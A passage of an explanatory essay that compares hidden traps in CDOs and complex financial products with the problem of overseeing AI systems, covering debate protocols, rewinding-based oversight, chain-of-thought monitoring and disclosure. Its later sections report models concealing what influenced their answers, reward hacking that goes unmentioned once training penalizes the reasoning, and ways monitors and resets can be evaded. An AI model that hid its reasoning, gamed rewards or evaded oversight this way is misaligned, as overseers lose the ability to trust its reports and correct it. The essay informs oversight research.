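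The table gives the lemon cost for several products, leaving out constant factors. *N* is the number of classes, *M* the number of pools, and *D* the number of loans in each pool. An all-or-nothing product pays either a fixed sum or nothing, as in the example above. A senior slice, the more common design, loses value gradually once defaults pass the threshold.

| Product | Buyer can rule out a trap | Buyer cannot |
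|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | n | n |
| CDO, all-or-nothing | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) |
| CDO, senior slice | n × N/(MD) | n × √(N/(MD)) |
| CDO-squared, all-or-nothing | close to 0 | N/4 |
| CDO-squared, senior slice | close to 0 | n × √(N/(MD)) |

Suppose there are 10,000 classes and 2,500 pools of 400 loans. The all-or-nothing CDO then has a lemon cost of about 0.2*n* for a buyer who can rule out a trap and about 2*n* for one who cannot. The second buyer would have been better off buying the loans directly. For the senior slice, the costs are about 0.01*n* and 0.1*n*. Pooling therefore still removes about nine-tenths of the lemon cost of selling the loans directly, even for a buyer who cannot check, though that buyer's remaining cost is ten times the other's. The all-or-nothing CDO-squared is by far the worst, with a lemon cost of *N*/4, which is nearly everything the product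 promised to pay.

Honest banks lose too, because nobody knows a simple way to prove that a set of pools contains no trap. Arora and colleagues describe a bank that values a dollar's worth of loans at 90 cents in cash and whose loan classes are 10 percent bad. Selling the loans directly costs this bank about 6.2 percent of what they would be worth if all were good, since buyers assume the worst. A single well-designed CDO reduces the loss to 1 percent. With many pools, the loss is about 2.3 percent if buyers can check for traps and 8.5 percent if they can't, close to the 9 percent the bank would lose by selling nothing. The last two figures rest on assumed prices, but they show how an honest bank can lose almost all the benefit of selling when buyers can't check.

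In the simplest model, buyers can catch the bank once the loans have defaulted, because a class in which every loan has defaulted is obviously bad. Arora and colleagues therefore change the model so that good classes have default rates anywhere from 20 to 80 percent and bad ones from 50 to 80 percent, which makes half of the good classes look just like bad ones. Ordinary pools must also fail fairly often, or the failures alone would reveal the trap. Under these conditions, and with a second hardness assumption, buyers who have lost money still cannot locate the trap. They may suspect tampering but have nothing specific to show a court. The CITP post reports this as a general result, but it depends on the altered model.

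### How safe is the assumption?

The theorem assumes that the planted dense subgraph problem is hard, which nobody has proved. In the comments on the CITP post, Barak corrected its claim that the buyer's problem is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns a problem's worst cases, but the buyer faces typical, randomly generated ones, so the theorem needs a stronger assumption than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The *Technical Perspective* that introduced the work in *Communications of the ACM* called the assumption plausible but warned that it could be false.

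This assumption has held up so far, but the evidence is indirect. Some of the evidence comes from the planted clique problem, in which the hidden dots are all joined to one another. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites a series of proofs that, for certain sizes, the planted dense subgraph problem is at least as hard as planted clique. But planted clique is itself only conjectured to be hard, and *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) still relies on that conjecture for cliques well below the square root of the number of dots.

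Other evidence relies on the low-degree heuristic, which assumes that if no simple polynomial in the graph's entries can separate planted graphs from random ones, no fast algorithm can either. Under this assumption, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) concludes that finding even part of a planted group takes a very long time when the group is only slightly denser than its surroundings. But the CDO buyer only has to notice that a group exists, which can be easier than finding it. The heuristic also has exceptions. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites another paper from this year titled *The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false*.

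A more general reason for caution came in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The company published the proof with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula grows exponentially (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). The result does not show that P = NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), and it doesn't directly affect planted subgraphs. But experts had believed the hypothesis largely because decades of effort had produced no counterexample, and the belief that planted dense subgraph is hard rests on the same kind of evidence and has been tested less.

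The theorem is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of pools grows without limit. Keith Irwin, commenting on the CITP post, objected that the theorem does not show how long it would take to price CDOs of the size banks sold, and that a buyer might get by with an approximate price. Barak accepted that the team had not studied real products thoroughly, but replied that real complications should only make pricing harder.

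### Fragile models, the rival explanation

Most economists explain the mispricing of CDOs before 2008 without appealing to computational limits. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed that small errors in the estimated risk of the loans lead to large errors in the price of a CDO. In the pool of 100 loans, for example, if each loan defaults with probability 55 percent instead of 50, the chance of failure rises from about 2 percent to about 13 percent, even if nobody has tampered with the pool. The estimate also assumes that loans default independently, but many American homeowners defaulted together.

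This explanation is better supported. Earlier studies had found that sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product could easily differ by 17 percent, and that even a single bank's valuations of different slices could contradict one another. Arora and colleagues themselves think faulty models are probably to blame. Nobody seems to have found a planted trap in a real set of CDOs, and Arora and colleagues expect that looking for one would be difficult because there is no public record of each firm's trades. A seller in 2006 also had little need for a trap that could defeat the best algorithms, because the rating agencies weren't running those algorithms.

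Arora and colleagues show that a buyer with perfect estimates could still lose money. The theorem matters mainly because a regulator who blamed only fragile models would ask for more data and more careful estimates, and these would not remove that risk.

### Products that leave nothing to search for

A buyer can refuse any product that could contain a trap, rather than search for the trap itself. Arora and colleagues sketch one way to do this. Whether the all-or-nothing CDO pays depends on a simple count of defaults, so a few bad loans can change the outcome. A payout formula that responded only to large numbers of bad loans would force the bank to build a denser trap, which known algorithms might find. They left the details to a later paper. They also suggest that the bank could fill its pools using random numbers from a trusted public authority.

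*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) gives a full construction. A regulator, or a seller who wants to attract buyers, fixes the graph in advance, so that slot 17, for example, always belongs to the same pools. The bank may put any loan in any slot. Buyers only have to check that the bank used the prescribed graph, which is easy. Mathematicians know how to build graphs that provably have no dense subgraphs, even though checking an arbitrary graph for them may be infeasible.

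Zuckerman uses expander graphs, which spread every small set of loans over nearly as many pools as possible. Suppose each loan belongs to 20 pools, and any set of up to 50 loans reaches at least 19 different pools per loan. Fifty bad loans then have 1,000 links to pools, and these links reach at least 950 different pools. At most 50 links can lead to a pool that already has a bad loan, so at least 900 pools contain exactly one. The bank cannot concentrate its bad loans however it places them. In this example, choosing the most harmful slots can shift the value of any slice by at most 10 percent of what a crude worst-case estimate would allow.

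(Zuckerman considers two simpler ways to force a random arrangement and rejects both. A bank told to scramble its loans using the current time could try many different times and keep the most profitable result. The digits of pi look random, but nobody has proved that they would produce a fair arrangement.)

The construction works when loans depend on shared conditions such as the housing market, which the simplest model leaves out. But it removes only the harm from dishonest placement. If every loan in the portfolio is bad, placement makes no difference, and the product passes Zuckerman's test while paying almost nothing. A buyer would still need good estimates of the loans' quality, and Coval, Jurek and Stafford locate the problem in those estimates.

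### Debate, and arguments nobody can refute

Researchers who want to check the answers of powerful AI systems face a similar search problem. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed leaving the search to a second AI system.

Suppose one AI system, Alice, states the total of a ledger of 1,024 pages, and the judge has time to add up one page. Alice must first give a total for each half. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and a second system, Bob, points to it. They repeat this with that half, and after ten rounds one page is left, which the judge adds up. Bob can expose any error this way, provided he has added up the whole ledger himself.

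Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with perfect play, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result still holds when some steps depend on human judgment, which the theory treats as a black box that gives answers without explaining them. A classic theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can also convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but its proof breaks down once the black box is added.

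The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that the method also needs two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of which must be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a case where lying is easier. In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is wrong but neither side can find the faulty step. Take the number 39,888,977 again, which is 5,683 times 7,019. Alice claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob must point to the range that contains 5,683. He can do this with a number this small, but if the number were thousands of digits long, he would have no feasible way to find its factors, even though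 a quick test could tell him that it has some. If Alice has split the possibilities into 1,000 ranges and her claim is false for only one of them, Bob will almost certainly guess wrong, and the judge will side with her.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that obfuscated arguments arose on their own in earlier experiments.

### Two ways to stop obfuscation

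Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave a first answer in 2024, called doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the repeated splitting. The debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, and an honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation. But for a large program, writing out the whole argument means documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

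Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, keeps the splitting but changes Bob's task. Alice divides her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and so on, until a human judges the last, simplest claim. In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted.

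Bob therefore no longer has to find the faulty step. Suppose Alice knows that one of her ten subclaims is false but can't tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, on which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by only about 1 point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win under this protocol if she can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable. They also prove that a dishonest Alice can't gain much on average against a suitable Bob, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. Bob needs computing power comparable to hers for this second result.

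The number ρ measures an argument's stability. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Up to a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without reversing the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. If each supporting study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 percent chance of changing. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1 percent chance of error in each step could be enough to invalidate it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

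Bob's computing needs also grow very fast with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The relevant factor is about 80 million times larger for ten subclaims than for two. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one could still be wrong. Perhaps most important, the proof shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train one. It builds Bob by a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, which nobody could do in practice.

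An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Doing without a truthful debater

Chen and colleagues drop the second debater and instead assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments it relies on are wrong. To pass off a wrong result, an AI system must then falsify more than that fraction, which the overseer can catch by checking judgments at random. If the fraction is 5 percent, 100 random checks would miss every false judgment less than once in 150 attempts. The AI system must also prove that it combined the judgments correctly, which takes up most of the protocol. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no efficient check can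 exist if the result depends on every judgment being right.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overseer's work further by rewinding the AI system, which can't be done with a person. The overseer saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the state and asks another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first. In a test on computations that made up to 67 million calls to a judge, the overseer needed only about 76 calls. The judge was a small program that recognizes handwritten digits, so the experiment shows that the protocol runs but doesn't test whether it works with human judgment. The guarantee also fails if the AI system can store notes anywhere the overseer doesn't reset.

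Guan and colleagues use no cryptography, partly because AI is bringing the unproven assumptions behind it under closer scrutiny. They cite the work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an example. The CDO buyer, by contrast, would benefit if one such assumption failed, because a fast algorithm for planted dense subgraph would let the buyer find the trap, even though it would weaken some cryptography.

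### How far the two problems are alike

With a tampered set of CDOs or an obfuscated argument, the overseer has everything in writing, but finding the flaw takes too much computation. Zuckerman's remedy is to restrict how the bank may build its pools, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly restrict which arguments Alice can win with. Both restrictions are meant to stop a small, well-placed set of flaws from deciding the outcome.

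However, no theorem carries results from one problem to the other, and the two differ in who knows what. The bank knows where its trap is. If an employee leaked the list of bad classes, a buyer could confirm the trap by counting, so rewards for informers or the threat of a lawsuit might expose it. Alice may not know which of her steps is false, in which case no penalty could make her reveal it. Bob knows that Alice is wrong, while the CDO buyer doesn't know whether there is a trap.

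An overseer can also do things to an AI system that no buyer could do to a banker. The overseer can rewind the system, as Guan and colleagues propose, or run more copies of it. In the prover-estimator theorem, Bob may consult Alice's model at every step of his computation.

How easily the town treasurer can check the AI system's advice about the swap depends on what it claims. "The contract would have saved money in most years since 1990" is a stable claim, since a few wrong years wouldn't overturn it, and the treasurer could check a random sample of years. But a single clause could falsify the claim that "nothing in these 200 pages lets the bank change the formula." If that clause is on one page, reading 20 pages at random will miss it nine times out of ten, and prover-estimator debate would save little work compared with reading everything. Zuckerman's approach fits this claim better, because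 if the bank had to use a standard contract, the treasurer would only need to read the bank's changes to it.

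## Requiring the adviser to disclose and explain

Few overseers will face a planted trap or an obfuscated argument. More often, the adviser has information the overseer could use, and the obvious remedy is to require the adviser to disclose it. An overseer can demand facts about the product, such as the honest valuations that Gibson never got from Bankers Trust, as well as what the adviser stands to gain and the reasons for its advice. Financial regulators have mostly required disclosure of facts and conflicts of interest, while AI researchers have paid more attention to reasons because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer.

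### Facts that buyers had but did not use

US securities law has relied on disclosure since the 1930s, on the theory that investors with all the relevant facts can look after themselves, so the government need not judge whether an investment is any good. *Disclosure's Failure in the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Schwarcz, 2008) argued that disclosure had failed for securities backed by subprime mortgages. Sellers had disclosed most, if not all, of the risks that later made the market collapse, typically in a prospectus and a supplement of nearly 200 pages each. Most buyers were institutions that could have paid someone to read these documents.

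Schwarcz offers two reasons why investors often didn't hire experts or read disclosures carefully. An expert's fee is a definite sum that a manager has to justify, while the benefit of understanding a security better is hard to quantify. Employees also had little to gain personally from careful reading. They could point to a high credit rating, and fund managers get little blame for a bad investment that their competitors also made.

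Schwarcz wrote this in 2008, when few people disputed that the documents had met the legal requirements, a view that now looks too generous. In 2015 a federal court in New York found that Nomura's documents had misdescribed the loans behind its securities, and it ordered Nomura and the Royal Bank of Scotland to pay $806 million. So part of what looked like a failure of disclosure was ordinary misstatement.

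In *Innovation, "Pure Information," and the SEC Disclosure Paradigm*, Hu argues that the problem with disclosure is its reliance on description. A company observes its own affairs and describes them to investors, but some products and banks have become too complex for English, accounting terms or charts to capture, and the company may misunderstand what it is describing. Hu's example is JPMorgan Chase, which lost about $6 billion on the "London Whale" credit derivatives in 2012. He proposes letting investors download the underlying data and analyze it themselves, which he calls "pure information". He acknowledges that they would lose the benefit of the company's own analysis. *Complex Risks, Disclosure Universes, and Modes of Information* adds a hybrid that combines descriptions with some of the data.

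Anyone who uses an AI agent faces a similar choice between the agent's summary of its work and the full log. The summary may leave out a mistake that the agent did not notice. The log contains the mistake but can easily be longer than anyone will read. Even reading all of it may not be enough to find the mistake, as Arora and colleagues showed for raw data on CDOs.

Gerding (2017), in *Can Technology Solve Information Overload and Complexity in Securities Disclosure?*, replies that Schwarcz and Hu underrate how often sellers make products complex on purpose, to mislead buyers or get around bank capital rules. He adds that the markets with the worst problems, including those for many asset-backed securities, tended to have fewer disclosure requirements, so their collapse is weak evidence against mandatory disclosure. He wants sellers to disclose why they created a security, what checks they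 carried out, and how everyone involved gets paid.

Better data and better descriptions should help if products are complex because finance is complex. But if sellers choose the complexity, they can respond to better descriptions by moving the bad news to parts of the product that the descriptions don't cover.

### Building a product around the advertised number

Structured products sold to households provide evidence on this. A structured product is an investment whose return follows a set formula linked to other assets, such as a stock index, so researchers can work out from the formula what the seller did. In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) used a program to scan descriptions of about 55,000 products sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. The program counted the features in each formula, counted the possible scenarios by looking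 for words such as "if" and "otherwise", and measured the length of the description. They also recorded each product's headline rate, the yearly return in the best case.

One of the products was Fixeo, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2010 with a headline rate of 8 percent a year. If a European stock index stood at or above its starting level after 18 months, Fixeo paid back 112 percent of the investment and ended. Otherwise it ran for three years, then paid 124 percent if the index was at or above its starting level and 100 percent if the index had fallen by no more than 40 percent. If the index had fallen further, investors lost the same percentage as the index, so they could lose everything.

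Complexity rose by more than 15 percent over the period, with almost no pause for the financial crisis. Products with higher headline rates were more complex, as were products that could lose the whole investment. When market interest rates fell, headline rates did not fall as far, and banks kept up the gap with more complex and riskier formulas. Headline rates averaged 8.2 percent, while the matured products with available data returned about 2 percent a year. (These averages cover different sets of products, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.)

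Célérier and Vallée think complex products may carry more risk because their formulas divide it more precisely among people who want different amounts of it, but that this wouldn't explain why the products also earned the banks more and did worse for investors. They estimated the banks' profit for only 141 products, all linked to the same index, so I would treat the size of the difference in profit cautiously. But falling interest rates make households more disappointed with ordinary savings accounts, without obviously increasing their need for precise risk sharing.

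Disclosure rules may have made matters worse. From November 2007, a European directive required sellers to disclose commissions and management fees. Célérier and Vallée suggest that this gave banks more reason to take their profit through a markup hidden in the formula. In the products they priced, this markup averaged 0.76 percent a year, slightly more than half the total cost. They could not isolate the directive's effect because it coincided with the financial crisis.

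*Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (Vokata, 2024) measured how much the terms in the fine print raise the advertised numbers. In one example, the same bank issued two products on the same day, linked to the same stock. The plain one advertised a 9.5 percent return and protection against the first 20 percent of any fall in the stock. The other advertised an 18 percent return and protection against a fall of up to 35 percent. But if the stock ever fell by more than 35 percent, even for a day, the second product's protection disappeared, and the investor bore all of any fall that remained when the product matured.

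Suppose someone puts $1,000 into each product for a year, and the stock drops 40 percent in the spring but ends the year down only 25 percent. The plain product pays the $95 return and deducts $50 for the last five percentage points of the fall, leaving $1,045. The other pays $180 and deducts $250, leaving $930.

Among 28,000 such products sold in the United States from 2006 to 2015, extra conditions like this raised the headline return by an average of 11 percentage points without raising what investors earned. Vokata estimates that investors lost $1.6 billion in excess fees as a result. The median investment was $25,000, so these were not small, careless purchases.

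The timing of sales provides the best evidence that the displayed number drove them. Banks usually fixed the headline rate before the selling period began. If the cost of the extra conditions changed before that date, the headline rate and sales changed too. If the cost changed afterwards, the product became a better or worse deal but its advertised numbers stayed the same, and sales did not respond.

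Gerding's argument therefore seems stronger for products like these. The seller knows which numbers the buyer reads and designs the product to make them look good. Training can have a similar effect on an AI system without anyone intending it. If human raters read the confident summary at the top of an answer and skip the calculations below, training will improve the summary but not necessarily the calculations.

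### A number that covers the whole contract

Germany's Federal Court of Justice required an adviser to disclose a different kind of number in a judgment of March 22, 2011 (case XI ZR 33/10). In 2005 Deutsche Bank had advised Ille, a medium-sized company that supplies washroom hygiene products, to buy a five-year swap on €2 million. The bank paid 3 percent, and Ille paid 1.5 percent in the first year. After that, if the gap between ten-year and two-year interest rates was below a level set in the contract, Ille's rate rose from the previous period's rate by three times the shortfall. If the gap stayed below that level, the rate kept rising, with no cap.

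On the day of signing, the swap was worth about minus €80,000 to Ille, or 4 percent of the notional amount. The bank didn't mention this. The gap in interest rates narrowed, and in January 2007 Ille paid about €567,000 to get out. The court awarded Ille about €541,000 in damages.

The judges accepted that customers know a bank wants to make a profit, so a bank selling its own product does not normally have to reveal its margin. But here the bank was advising Ille and had tilted the contract against it in a way that Ille could not see. The court treated the negative starting value as evidence of a serious conflict of interest, which the bank had to disclose even though an economist had represented Ille in the discussions. In April 2015, in a case brought by a town, the court extended the duty to simpler swaps and made clear that the bank must state the amount of the negative value. It made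 an exception for swaps that match a loan from the same bank.

Under this rule, the treasurer in the opening example would have learned that the proposed swap started at minus $600,000. This figure is harder to manipulate than a headline rate because it covers the whole contract, so any bad condition the bank adds to raise the headline rate also lowers the starting value. The figure still depends on the bank's model and honesty, as Gibson discovered, and the ruling doesn't tell us whether customers who see it turn down bad swaps.

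AI advice rarely has a market value, but some measures cover the whole result, as a market value does. A company that uses a coding agent could measure what share of the agent's changes its engineers later had to undo. That figure would include mistakes of every kind, even those the agent had explained convincingly. The company should count the reversals itself, because an agent that counted them could lower the figure without improving the code.

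### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The German court assumed that a customer who learns of a conflict can allow for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this assumption with jars of coins. Some students saw a jar briefly from a distance and estimated how much money it held. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

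When the estimators knew of the conflict, they went about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 when they didn't. But the advice had risen by $4, so their estimates rose from about $17 to about $18. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount. They may also have felt freer to mislead people the experimenters had warned.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but were more likely to follow it, because turning it down now seemed like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when people decided in private, or when they could change their minds later.

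Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid their conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. Church and Kuang's *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients could punish the adviser at some cost to themselves. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers of professional norms that put the client first. Disclosure therefore won't necessarily backfire, but regulators have little reason to expect it to work without some threat or norm to support it.

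Disclosing a conflict can also distract people from the price. In a 2004 experiment by Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, mortgage customers compared loans from brokers and direct lenders. When customers saw the broker's pay but not the lender's profit, more of them chose a loan that cost more, because the broker's pay made the broker's loan look expensive.

In 2019 the Australian and Dutch financial regulators collected evidence like this in a joint report, *Disclosure: Why It Shouldn't Be the Default*. Dutch advertisements for consumer credit had long carried the warning "Borrowing money costs money". People recognized the slogan, but the Dutch regulator found no sign that it changed their behavior. In an Australian study of home insurance, around two in five participants chose the worst policy on offer in some conditions, even with a simplified fact sheet.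 The regulators concluded that disclosure leaves the customer to deal with complexity that the firm created, and that a firm can comply with the rules while designing its sales process to undermine them. They no longer wanted disclosure to be the first remedy governments try, though they did not propose abolishing it.

An AI system can have a conflict of interest if its developer earns money when the system recommends a partner's product. The developer knows about this arrangement and can disclose it. People may find it easier to reject advice from a machine than from a person, since there is nobody to offend, but this is a guess. The exaggeration in the coin experiment could still appear, because if raters mark down advice that comes with a warning, training could favor more emphatic advice.

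Other biases arise in training without the developer's knowledge, so the developer cannot disclose them. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who found that a model's own values covertly biased its answers. To detect such a bias, an overseer has to look at the system's reasons or its behavior.

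### Whether written reasoning shows the real reasons

Many language models produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A banker's private thoughts about a swap leave no such record. This gives anyone overseeing an AI system a large advantage, but only if the written reasoning includes what actually influenced the answer.

Duzan and Stickland tested seven models from several developers. They recorded each model's ordinary choice, for example between two airlines. They then added an irrelevant detail, such as a passing remark that one of the airlines had been criticized for its labor practices, and checked whether the choice changed. If it did, a separate AI monitor read the model's written reasoning and judged whether the detail had affected the choice. Duzan and Stickland made this task easy by telling the monitor exactly which detail to look for. In another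 version, the user told the model to act on the detail and conceal that it had.

The table shows the percentage of cases with an influence in which the monitor detected it. The last column shows the results with an added instruction that a well-meaning developer might use to keep a model focused on relevant matters.

| Task | Passing remark or pattern | Order to act on it and hide it | Passing remark plus instruction to stay focused |
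|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16 | 62 | 5 |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57 | 68 | 25 |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5 for six models, 75 for the seventh | 60 | not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 93 | 94 | 57 |

Models revealed an influence more often when a user had ordered them to hide it, because the order gave them something to reason about and they tended to discuss it. A passing remark could change a model's choice without appearing in its reasoning. Most tests of monitoring use explicit orders or incentives to hide something, so their results are probably too optimistic about how well monitoring detects ordinary bias.

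The last column should worry anyone who deploys these systems. For everyday choices, telling the model to focus on practical factors such as price barely reduced how often the remark changed its choice, but it did reduce how often the monitor could detect this. A developer who saw fewer mentions of irrelevant details might think the instruction had removed the bias.

Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. Duzan and Stickland split the damaging fact about an airline into a chain of ownership and contracts, scattered through the prompt, which a model could follow only by working through it in writing. A monitor's detection rate rose from 12 to 51 percent. The stronger Claude models needed chains of 15 links before this worked, while the others needed six, so the protection may weaken as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. The models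 date from 2025, and the monitor saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning because the developer does not release the full text.

The explanation that accompanies an answer is an even poorer guide than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a test in which 12 models received hints pointing to a particular answer. The hint appeared in the written reasoning in 87.5 percent of cases but in the final answer in only 28.6 percent. These figures come from counting keywords, and a model can mention a hint without disclosing that it relied on it. Results also depend a good deal on the method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one method rated 69.7 percent of cases as faithful and another, applied to the same kind of material, rated 82.6 percent. The two disagreed most over hints about what the user wanted to hear.

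### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Written reasoning is useful partly because developers usually try not to reward or punish it. To estimate what happens when they do, Google analyzed an existing training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without properly doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The analysis appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Dragan and Popa (2026) present Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

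Over the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent, according to the passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

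If the signs are a fair measure of the shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites an earlier study by Baker and colleagues that deliberately produced a similar result by including a monitor of the reasoning in the training reward. It also cites evidence that models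 can learn to obscure their reasoning even when training judges only their final output, so hiding the reasoning from the grader is not a complete solution.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the training reward, including in models it later released. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes an error that did this in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood estimates that reading 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have revealed it. This is right if the samples are representative, since the chance of missing an 8 percent problem 100 times in a row is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes,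 and the same check would almost certainly have missed it. For such cases, Redwood suggests changing only the written reasoning and seeing whether the score changes.

The Bankers Trust tapes were similarly valuable because the bank's staff talked as if no client would ever hear them. If the bank had docked traders' pay for every embarrassing remark, they would have made fewer of them on tape, but Gibson would have lost just as much money.

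### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Even an honest explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that even wrong explanations often make an answer seem more reliable. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct.

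An experiment can separate understanding from mere trust only if the advice is often wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), every participant sees four correct and four incorrect answers, with the full written reasoning, a summary of it or another form of explanation. A useful explanation raises acceptance of the correct answers and lowers acceptance of the incorrect ones, whereas one that raises acceptance of all eight equally only makes people more trusting.

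In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that some explanations did help. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from an AI system. In hard mazes, they relied less on wrong advice when the system also highlighted its suggested route, because they could follow the line and see where it ran through a wall. Explanations that took as much effort to check as the maze itself gave no such benefit.

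I think this is the most useful finding for an overseer, because it connects explanation with the checkable answers discussed earlier. The reader can test a highlighted route directly, just as they can test the factors of a large number, and doesn't have to decide whether it sounds sensible. Three paragraphs on why a swap suits the town's long-term strategy don't allow such a test.

### What to ask for

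The treasurer should ask the bank for the swap's starting value in dollars, in writing, before they discuss how much the town will save. The treasurer should also ask the AI company whether anyone pays it when the system recommends a product. It would be better for a town lawyer or auditor to deliver the answer than for the system to do so, and the treasurer should then have at least a night to think it over, given what Sah and colleagues found about pressure.

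The treasurer should ask the AI system to support every important claim with a page and clause of the contract. Checking a claim such as "The bank cannot change the formula (page 31, clause 4)" takes a minute and would expose a made-up citation, though it could miss an exception elsewhere in the contract. The treasurer can also borrow Duzan and Stickland's method and ask the same question several times with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the bank's name. If the recommendation changes consistently with the name, the name is influencing it, even if the system gives other reasons.

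An organization that oversees AI on a larger scale should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalized the written reasoning, and how the developer checked. It should also ask for the full reasoning where the developer will provide it, since a summary adds another layer of description. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its reasoning unusually well, and nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. A developer's answers can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

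Disclosure has probably become a formality if every product carries the same text, or if nobody can remember a decision that it changed. A signature confirming that the customer has read the document is another bad sign, because it protects the seller even if the customer understood nothing. If the disclosed figures keep improving while results do not, somebody may be managing the figures, as the banks did with headline rates.

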